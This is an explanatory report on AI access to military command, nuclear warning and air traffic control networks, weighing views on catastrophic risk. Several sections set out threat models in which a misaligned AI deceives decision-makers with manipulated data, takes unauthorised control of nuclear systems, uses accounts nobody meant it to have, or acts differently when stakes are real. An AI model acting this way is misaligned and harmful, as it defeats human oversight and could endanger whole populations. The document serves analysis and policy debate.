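# AI Access to Military Command, Radar and Air Traffic Systems: How It Could Fail and What Would Prevent It

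## Command networks, radar and air traffic control, and what it means for an AI to have access

Armed forces, missile warning centres and air traffic controllers all work through networks that collect reports from sensors, combine them into a picture of what is happening, and carry instructions back out to ships, missile crews or pilots. The main concern about artificial intelligence (AI) in these networks is that an AI system could cause harm on a large scale, whether somebody gave it access or it gained access without being asked to. How likely that is depends partly on how AI systems behave, and partly on which steps computers already perform and which of those steps need a person's approval.

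### From a sensor to an order

Command and control consists of the people, procedures and networks through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. A radar, satellite or drone detects an object and reports it. Staff in an operations centre compare the report with others and judge what the object is. A commander with authority over the kind of action being considered decides what to do and sends the order to a unit, such as a ship or a missile battery. The unit reports the result, which staff use to update their picture of the situation.

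Decision-support software now does much of the comparing. It sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover such software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined strike. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, civilians' social media posts and satellite images of hidden vehicles, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in position, but the remaining munition has a larger blast radius. The authorising commander, with another officer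 and a military lawyer, has to weigh the target's escape against the added risk to civilians. Only people authorise force in this example, but they choose among options the software drew up, for a target from a list the software ranked.

### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear command and control warns of nuclear attack and carries orders about nuclear weapons. The retired general Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that US doctrine has separate terms for the president's exercise of authority and for the facilities, communications and people that make it possible, though everyday usage does not distinguish them. The American version consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its "always/never"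 requirement: forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without such an order.

Early warning systems consist of the satellites and ground radars that detect missile launches and the centres that assess their data. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars follow it through the middle of its flight. Computers automatically raise an alert when the incoming data exceed preset thresholds. In the United States, two independent systems have to detect the threat (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, 2025). These systems work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). A fault that affects one kind of sensor is therefore less likely to affect the other.

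The alert goes to command centres such as the one in the Pentagon, where officials check it against further sources. If the alert appears genuine, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which would carry out a launch, explains the options. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the control of nuclear forces, the president then picks from a book of prepared plans or, if time allows, asks for another, and gives the order after proving identity with codes from a card carried at all times. The defence secretary or an officer in the Pentagon's command centre may confirm where the order came from, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule it.

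US nuclear command differs from the ordinary chain of command partly because the president alone holds an authority that conventional forces spread over many commanders. (India and Pakistan put nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by the prime minister.) It also differs in how little time there may be to decide. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine closer to shore perhaps half that. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the warning and decide. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said land-based missiles would be fired about two minutes after an order for an immediate response, with no way to reverse the launch. A president could also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may survive an attack.

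Saltini and colleagues list software used in nuclear command that characterises possible threats, tracks which forces are ready, presents options to leaders, and composes the authenticated launch message once a person has decided. Most nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, and Shanahan points to a far larger number of ordinary sensors and networks that feed into the nuclear system or could do so.

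### Civil air traffic control

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and moving. Controllers give instructions, but they do not command in the military sense, and pilots fly the aircraft. Towers handle the airport itself, approach facilities handle the airspace around it, and en route centres handle high-altitude traffic between airports. The sensors, however, are closely related to military ones.

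Primary radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. The delay gives the distance and the position of the rotating antenna gives the direction, but the echo doesn't identify the aircraft. Primary radar can also miss aircraft. According to *Section 5. Surveillance Systems* in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, mountains and the curve of the earth hide low aircraft, heavy cloud can mask them, and a light aeroplane returns less of the signal than an airliner.

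In secondary radar, a ground station transmits a request, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code that air traffic control has assigned and usually with the altitude. The reply is much stronger than a radar echo and makes the aircraft easy to identify, but an aircraft whose transponder has failed sends no reply. A third source is the position broadcast, called ADS-B. The aircraft calculates its position from navigation satellite signals and transmits it about once a second. These broadcasts can cover places where hills make radar impractical, but their quality depends on the equipment on board.

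At the en route centres, a computer system called ERAM combines all this with the flight plans that crews file. The business aviation association NBAA (2015) described it as processing the plans and fusing radar and broadcast positions into a common picture. According to the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, it runs at 20 centres, can take in data from 64 radars and lets controllers track 1,900 aircraft at a time. It has two identical channels so that neither is a single point of failure, meaning one component whose fault or compromise brings down or takes over the whole system. AIN's *FAA Declares New En Route Automation System Operational* (2015) lists its connections to airport towers, approach facilities, the FAA's national command centre and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

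The centres depend on a telecommunications network, the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure, which the contractor L3Harris operates. It carries voice, radar and flight data. The FAA meant it to replace seven older networks, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Meeting FTI Transition Goals* (2008). The same office (2010) reported that the network reached more than 4,000 FAA sites and some Defense Department facilities. The FAA is now moving from hardwired circuits to internet-protocol technology, as Rocheleau, then its acting head, told Congress. A network can use that technology without being connected to the public internet.

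Even this leaves out most of the equipment. GAO's *FAA Actions Are Urgently Needed to Modernize Aging Systems* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, gives a total of 138 air traffic control systems. More are coming, including a system for managing routes called SMART. Lawmakers discussed it at a hearing covered in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

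### Loss of data and false data

On 13 November 2026, a technician installing a router in Arkansas set off a flood of messages that disrupted the telecommunications network. Radar and radio signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en route centres, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Controllers reported the trouble, and the government ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off but lets those in the air land. This was a loss of data, which users notice because the information disappears. False data is harder to notice because it looks right.

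The Traffic Information Service, a cockpit service described in the FAA's manual, can both lose data and show wrong data. It sends pilots the positions of nearby aircraft from ground radar. If an update goes missing and the display is more than six seconds old, a "coasting" message appears, and after a minute without updates the service shows as unavailable, so the pilot knows what is missing. But the service can't detect whether the pilot's own aircraft is reporting its altitude correctly, and if that equipment fails, the display can be wrong without any message. The FAA advises pilots who suspect this to check the altitude with air traffic control. Radar can also show wrong data. When layers of warm air bend the beam toward the ground, blips can appear on the controller's screen where no aircraft is flying. People can notice a blank screen unaided, but they usually need a second source,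 or a good reason to distrust the first, to notice a false blip.

### Levels of access, and how an AI comes by them

Access means what an AI is able to do in a system, whatever its instructions are. An AI with read access receives tracks, messages or flight plans but cannot change what anyone else receives. An AI with advisory access shows users information such as a label, a ranking or a recommendation. An AI with command access can issue instructions that equipment or people carry out without a further decision. Software bought as an adviser still has command access if its account can send orders.

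An authority may grant an AI access on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention the reported integration of Anthropic's AI model Claude into Palantir's military product, the Maven Smart System. An administrator may also grant access carelessly, by giving a program wider permissions than its task needs. Shanahan worries about a less obvious route, in which staff use a general-purpose language model for some non-nuclear purpose, its output shapes a broader assessment, and that assessment feeds into nuclear planning with no note that part of it came from an AI. The AI then has a small influence on nuclear planning that nobody decided to give it. Finally, an AI may take access without permission. This concern applies mainly to AI agents, which use software tools and accounts to carry out tasks over many steps with little or no instruction between them, and so might use an account or connection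 that nobody meant them to have. Any of these routes can lead to any level of access, from reading to command.

When an AI can act, the person's role in its decisions matters as much as the AI's level of access. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no one can approve or stop it in time. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) uses a finer, five-level scale. At the lowest level, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person makes the decisions. In the middle, it carries out limited tasks under supervision. At the highest level, it adapts and directs itself, and people influence it beforehand through testing and limits on use.

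These terms describe particular actions better than whole systems. In missile warning, for example, an alert can go out without anyone's approval, but a launch needs the president's. Since 2022, US policy, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, has kept a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use. This wording appears to cover the information behind a decision as well as the launch. According to Cortino and Murphy, the United States argued in its response for a 2024 United Nations report that "human in the loop" obscures what autonomy involves, because many weapon platforms in common use already operate with minimal human interaction.

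### One radar track, step by step

Suppose a coastal radar picks up an aircraft 40 miles out, flying toward a naval base at eight miles a minute, so it will arrive in five minutes. Nobody at the base knows that it is a cargo plane whose transponder and position broadcast have failed. The base's air defence network sends its data to an AI system.

Suppose an AI with read-only access receives a radar track that has no matching transponder code or flight plan. It records the mismatch but changes nothing on anyone's screen. The officer on watch can correct the same errors as without the AI by checking a second radar, radioing the pilot, or phoning the civil air traffic centre, which might take 90 seconds. Studying the same track more closely will not reveal a fault in the radar itself.

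If the AI then labels the track "probably hostile", it is already giving advice, even though it recommends no action, because other people will read the label. Anyone who looks at the bare track can see that the identity is missing, but for those who see only the label, missing data has become false data. The officer can overrule the label if the display still shows what it is based on. If the label has already gone out to a ship and a neighbouring base, the correction has to reach both.

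Next the AI recommends responses in ranked order, with readying the missile battery first, sending up fighters to look second, and a radio warning third. The commander can refuse these options, reorder them or ask for another, and nobody has yet done anything that would need undoing. But the ranking depends on the aircraft being labelled hostile. A commander who asks only whether missiles are a sensible answer to a hostile aircraft will probably conclude that they are. To catch the mistake, the commander has to ask why the aircraft was labelled hostile, and by then two of the five minutes may have gone.

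Finally, the AI acts. With a human in the loop, it prepares the firing order and waits for approval. It does not fire while the commander is still on the telephone, which saves the cargo plane but would be the wrong result if the aircraft were hostile. With a human on the loop, the AI announces that it will fire in 30 seconds unless someone stops it. The call takes 90 seconds, so the commander has to stop the launch because of a doubt and find out afterwards whether it was justified. With the human out of the loop, the last chance to correct anything was when someone wrote the rules on what the system may fire at or decided to switch it on.

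The kind of order matters too. Fighters the AI has sent up can turn back after a radio call, and their pilots may well recognise a cargo plane when they reach it. Once a missile is in flight, people have much less chance to correct a mistake, and possibly none.

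## Three views of the danger

People who study AI in command, warning and air traffic systems disagree about how dangerous it is, partly because they mean different things by a catastrophe. Some think the access itself is the danger, however well the AI performs. Others, including the Pentagon's current leaders, believe armed forces must adopt AI quickly and that falling behind is the greater danger. Sceptics believe separate networks, varied equipment and human procedures make an AI-caused catastrophe unlikely, and that ordinary faults deserve more attention. Hardly any author fits one of these positions exactly.

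### Access as the danger

Torges (2026) begins *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, by describing how officers at each level break an order such as "Take and hold this island" into narrower ones, until somebody tells a helmsman where to steer. This works only if people obey, but Torges points out that they also keep a little room for their own judgment. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. A corrupt order from the top therefore has to get past many people.

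Suppose an order to fire on a parliament passes through five officers, each with an independent one in five chance of refusing. The order gets through about one time in three. If software that always obeys replaces four of the officers, the order gets through four times in five. These numbers are invented and show only the direction of the effect, because real officers influence one another and a plotter would choose them with care.

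Automation has begun at the lower end of this chain. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and works out the individual manoeuvres and attacks for the rest of the swarm. The person then commands from one level higher. Torges sees nothing in principle that would stop the process there. At the limit, one person commands a wholly autonomous force, and whoever takes over that position controls the force. The risk rises long before that point, as fewer people or machines control a decisive share of the force, because an attacker can compromise a handful much more easily than a thousand.

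Torges describes three threats that arise when AI systems direct large parts of a military force. An outside enemy could hack the systems. Insiders who control them could stage a coup. The systems themselves could make catastrophic mistakes, or they could be misaligned, pursuing aims their developers and users did not intend, and use their position to disempower the government. Making the systems readier to refuse orders would hinder coup plotters, who, like hackers, benefit from obedient machines. But it might also give a misaligned system, which is dangerous because it disobeys, more room to follow its own judgment. Torges draws on nuclear command for safeguards against both problems, such as requiring more than one party to authorize the use of force.

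Torges expects this concentration as a by-product of armed forces seeking more capability for less money, so nobody has to want it. Once one country has automated, its rivals may feel they have to follow. The evidence so far comes from the edge of the armed forces, where pilots direct drones, so the argument is mainly a projection of present trends. The catastrophe in this view is the loss of control over a decisive share of a country's armed strength. That could happen without a nuclear detonation, and conceivably with few deaths at first.

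Arms control advocates reach a similar conclusion without assuming that a machine commands anyone. They fear nuclear use through miscalculation, which might happen even if AI has only an advisory role. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball argued that AI in nuclear operations will probably raise this risk because people will lose effective control over the decisions. Kimball is also concerned about the plans behind a decision, since software that speeds up planning leaves less time to examine the plans it produces. A president with only minutes to choose among prepared plans depends heavily on how they were written.

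Kimball also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was referring to data analysis, not authority to launch, but Kimball expects the trouble to start with analysis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, agree that present systems are already dangerous. They argue that AI can amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation, and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

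Science advisers to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, worried that keeping a human in charge of the final decision may be necessary but insufficient (NTI, 2025). One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that this bias replaces a commander's judgment with deference. It also describes a second problem, which it calls algorithmic monoculture. When many headquarters use the same model, they lose the variety of thinking that would let one of them notice what the others have missed. This resembles Torges's single point of failure, except that authority remains spread among many commanders, who may all accept the same mistake even though each is free to refuse.

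The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that someone who cannot learn why a system recommended a strike cannot meaningfully authorise it. The group wants armed forces to document every use of AI in an operation so that investigators can audit it. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) lists AI in military decisions among the world's catastrophic risks. It warns that time to govern this use is running out, because armed forces find it hard to remove a system once their institutions have adapted to it. Countries that ignore the existing voluntary principles face no penalty.

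### The case for adopting AI quickly

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the whole military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a commentary hostile to the policy, quotes his memo as saying that the United States should build on its lead over its adversaries and make its forces "more lethal and efficient". In June the president issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*.

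The military argument behind these orders is that AI would save time. Kimball's speech quotes and criticises a 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which described how data about a target passes from a sensor through a series of people before it reaches a weapon. The commission predicted that AI would automate some of the stages. It saw the people in this chain as a source of delay, whereas Torges values their hesitation.

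A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez said the dramatic change will come less from drones than from command and control, because AI can coordinate many units faster and at a larger scale than people can. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) considers wars that move faster than human thought. Victory would then depend on military education, on how well officers understand AI, and on the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose that subordinates can act on without further orders. People would still be responsible for the use of force, but they would exercise much of that responsibility before the fighting started.

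The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows why officers find this persuasive. US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) takes this as proof that AI is now at the heart of American warfighting. US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. Later the Iranians were trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find and destroy them. A staff that takes an hour to check a report will often act too late. But that pace also limits how long anyone can spend questioning a single target, so advocates of adoption have to show that staff can still check targets adequately at that speed.

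Supporters of military AI answer that people check badly. In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, pointed to an analysis of civilian casualties that US forces had caused in Afghanistan. Misidentified targets accounted for roughly half of the casualties examined, and Work argued that AI could eventually reduce the number by recognising legitimate targets better than people do. On this view, delay also harms people. Torges concedes part of this and lists endurance among the advantages of autonomous systems. But Work's figure covers only human errors, so it does not show that an AI would make fewer in the same conditions.

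The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* describes a recent failure involving a person's use of AI. An intelligence report from the spring of 2026 wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and US forces came close to boarding it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, said that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report, and that the chatbot was not designed for targeting. Advocates can fairly reply that the lesson is to choose better tools, as a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The article recommends that the Pentagon test each model for a particular task, approve it for that task only, and hold to directive 3000.09, which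 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That directive does not cover decision-support software, so it would not have applied to the chatbot.

The advocates disagree about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, from the New Paradigms Forum, argues for using AI because a president would have so little time to decide. Today, a president who wanted to spare certain targets could hardly get a new plan in a few minutes. An AI decision aid might estimate the military and civilian effects of several alternatives in that time, and so allow a more careful choice. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further and proposed an automated American system that would guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack. A reply in War on the Rocks, the online journal that had published their proposal, called it a recipe for disaster, based on an unrealistic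 view of the threat and too much faith in future automation.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, also reject automated launch, but they explain why a government might want it. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology. They argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe. If Russia threatened a nuclear attack on Britain for defending Estonia, Britain could expect Russian leaders to back down at the last moment, because Britain and its allies would retaliate. Setting a computer to launch when its sensors detect intervention would take away the leaders' chance to back down, which may make the threat more credible.

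*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested how more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public responded to an automated nuclear threat. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. They were randomly assigned to read that the threat depended on either an automated system or ordinary human control. When the threat was automated, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it, and members of parliament were nine points more likely to favour backing down.

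Schwartz and Horowitz call these effects meaningful but modest, and they point out an inconsistency. More members of parliament wanted to give way to the automated threat, but on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates, and that uncertainty about a nuclear attack was enough to make some of them cautious. The number of politicians is also small. If about fifty read each version, a difference of nine percentage points is only four or five people. Participants also read as a fact that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove this without revealing how the system worked.

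Two months before the August article, P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, disputed the premise of its experiment. No published reply has challenged the experiment itself. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders are too confident in their own judgment to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. There are also serious technical obstacles, since there is no data from nuclear wars to train a system on and an enemy might manipulate its inputs.

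The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Schwartz and Horowitz also think that most leaders would refuse. One precedent that supports them is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which watched for signs of a nuclear attack and, if contact with the leadership failed, passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. A person still had to act, but Soviet leaders had arranged in advance to give up the decision. The survey result also depends only on a threatened country taking the possibility of automation seriously. But if Singer is right and everyone knows it, that country would recognize the threat as a bluff.

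Singer worries instead that AI may feed an arms race, mislead leaders about what their forces can do, and guide manoeuvring missiles that leave them less than ten minutes to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz accept more autonomy in conventional drones, with safeguards, because countries will field more drones than people can manage and because autonomous drones are less vulnerable to jamming. They consider the risk much smaller because these drones are so much less destructive. That may be true of each drone, but Torges worries about who controls all of them together.

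Most advocates of rapid adoption want to avoid the catastrophe of defeat by a country that automated sooner, along with the deaths that slower and more tired forces would cause or suffer. Schwartz and Horowitz also include nuclear use and a successful nuclear threat.

### The case that catastrophe is unlikely

Sceptics start with the obstacles an AI would face. Operators may keep a network physically separate from all outside networks, which is called an air gap, and the AI would need a way across. In American missile warning, it would also have to mislead both kinds of sensor, the officials who check their reports, and a president who is free to wait. An error that defeats one of these protections would not necessarily defeat the next.

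A 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested a more extreme version of the fear, that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

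The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three routes to nuclear war from RAND's report. A government could place AI in the chain of nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive decision-makers with messages about an adversary or manipulated technical data. Or it could take control of nuclear systems without authorisation if safeguards weakened in the future. The RAND team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". It also concluded that, to cause extinction by any method, an AI would need to have that objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.

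How reassuring the RAND result is depends on the meaning of "extinction". A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would not qualify, since more than 800,000 people would remain. Vermeer explains the nuclear result mostly by the limits of the weapons. Even an AI able to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people live too far apart and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer still calls such a war "cataclysmic", so Kimball could accept the RAND result entirely and have just as much reason to worry.

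The explanation also assumes from the start that the AI has access, so it offers little evidence about whether air gaps and launch procedures would keep an AI out. The list of requirements is more useful on that question, since control of physical systems is a separate and difficult step. Vermeer insists that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four required abilities, perhaps without meaning to. The study team could not rule out AI causing extinction through engineered disease, and it concluded that mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

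*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the study's main conclusion overconfident. RAND left out the case that worries many AI researchers most, in which people lose control of a highly capable system that can shape their beliefs or pay them to do what it cannot do itself. The reply admits that this case is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle it.

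The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They treat progress in AI methods, product development and adoption as separate processes, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that came too late to help in real use. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators careful about adopting such tools.

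Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer fears of misalignment. They argue that an AI has to perform reliably in less critical decisions before anyone gives it access to consequential ones, and that a system that misreads its instructions will fail before it gets that far. They treat deception by a model as an engineering problem and say AI can help to detect it. The main defences, in their view, lie outside the model, in better network security and protection of critical infrastructure, which work against both hackers and misaligned AI. They call catastrophic misalignment, but not nuclear war, a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not yet know whether its true probability is above zero.

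They also call military AI an area of concern but do not discuss it, so applying their argument to command systems extends it beyond what they wrote. The argument fits air traffic control better than armed forces because, as they note, aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards and can penalise companies that fall short. In the military, a president and a defence secretary have ordered faster adoption, and GenAI.mil gained its users within months of its launch in December 2025. The analyst in the Chinese ship case used a chatbot that had not first proved itself in smaller matters. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty about weapons and battle-planning systems. Many of these draw on models from civilian researchers, who may not know that armed forces use their work, sometimes without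 rigorous validation.

Air traffic control and missile command also differ in how far institutions can learn from failure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the stock market crash of May 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, and after which regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Air traffic control can often learn in this way, because a controller can stop departures while technicians find the fault. A country that launches missiles on a false warning may not get a second chance, so the rules have to be right before the first serious failure. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution can be justified, but they ask for stronger reasons when a restriction rests on harm that nobody has yet seen, and for governments to consider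 first whether greater resilience would be enough.

People who worry mainly about ordinary faults, such as the one that a router installation set off in November 2026, also want resilience. In their view, money spent guarding against a hypothetical hostile AI could have gone to a second communications line or a spare part. They take seriously the harm that faults already cause, such as stranded passengers and, in the worst case, a collision. Many of the same repairs would help against an AI, since a backup works whatever brought down the main system. They would help less against false data, because a backup fed by the same sensor would carry the same error.

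### Where the views part

Part of this dispute is about values, which experiments can't settle. Someone who thinks losing a war to an authoritarian rival is the worst outcome will accept risks that Torges would not, and someone concerned only with extinction will find most of the argument irrelevant. But the three positions also rest on different beliefs about how AI, people and networks behave, which evidence can inform.

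The sceptics' case depends first on whether the separation between networks holds in practice, even when staff work around it for convenience. If an AI in an office system can reach a command network through an account or connection that an administrator forgot, their case is much weaker. If it cannot, the danger depends mainly on what governments choose to connect, and they can still change those decisions.

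They also disagree about what an AI does with authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI's good conduct in small matters to be a fair guide to its conduct in large ones. They may be wrong if a crisis differs too much from the tests, or if a model behaves differently when the stakes are real. Advocates of adoption need a model that both obeys and gives sound advice when the enemy is trying to confuse it.

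Nearly everyone in this debate relies on human approval, so it matters a great deal how many errors people catch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI had proposed all 10,000 targets of the Iran campaign, that two per cent, or 200, were wrong, and that people reviewed every one. If the reviewers caught 95 per cent of the mistakes, ten would get through, and if they caught half, a hundred would. A Lawfare podcast answers those who want more AI in nuclear decisions with cases from the history of missile warning in which a person doubted the machine and was right. But automation bias makes it uncertain how often people will do this when the machine is usually correct and time is short.

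Finally, they differ on how far one failure would spread. Torges and the critics of shared models expect an error or a hijacked command to spread widely, because so many units would take orders or advice from the same source. Sceptics expect it to stop at the next independent sensor, separate network or person with a telephone. The answer may well differ between a missile warning centre, a drone force and an air traffic network, because they are designed to handle failure differently.

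## Whether an AI can reach military and air traffic systems

American officials have had doubts since at least 1983 about the separation between command networks and the outside world, which sceptics rely on. That year, President Reagan watched the film *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for video games connects by telephone to the computer in charge of launching the military's missiles and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it for a week and answered that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

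Fred Kaplan tells this story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. He also writes that the film's writers worried their plot was far-fetched and asked Willis Ware, a computer security specialist at RAND, about it. Ware told them that the real computer was supposedly closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Together, the film and Ware's answer show all three ways an AI might get access. A military could grant it, an intruder could take it, or staff could leave a way in for their own convenience.

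In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which warned that government computers were highly vulnerable to unauthorised access and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting them. Many in Congress did not want a military intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers. A 1987 law made the agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for civilian security standards. Air traffic control is on the civilian side.

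### Access granted on purpose

The Pentagon mainly uses three networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified business and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries secret material and JWICS carries top-secret material, and both are air-gapped.

GenAI.mil, the platform for commercial AI models, has by far the most users and handles the least sensitive work. It began with Google's Gemini. Staff have also been able to use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok since the end of August, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive information but not for secrets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article on remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reports 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents. Williams, in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding*, reports that staff use the agents in about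 25,000 sessions a day, on unclassified networks and mostly for routine office work.

Many of the 100,000 agents inside the Pentagon may not be agents in the sense used here. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all, or to connect it to an email inbox. The platform offered no API, which would let other software use a model. Staff can save instructions for a repeated task, such as filling in travel forms, and some of the 100,000 are probably just saved instructions of this kind.

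Commercial models also run on the classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on them (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The best-known military use of these models is in the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

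Use of Maven is spreading across the US military. Until October the Marine Corps could use it only in certain commands and only on SIPRNet. A new licence covers every command, including the reserves, on any network the user is authorised to access. Marines also now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually, so an error in the system could affect both the reports that go into a commander's picture and the way the software combines them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that other services are moving in the same direction and that Maven has already replaced several older Pentagon systems.

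The model inside Maven has changed. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the Iran strikes. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Vincent reports that Maven's users had moved to ChatGPT and Grok by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several models could reduce the monoculture that critics fear if different headquarters use different models or check one against another.

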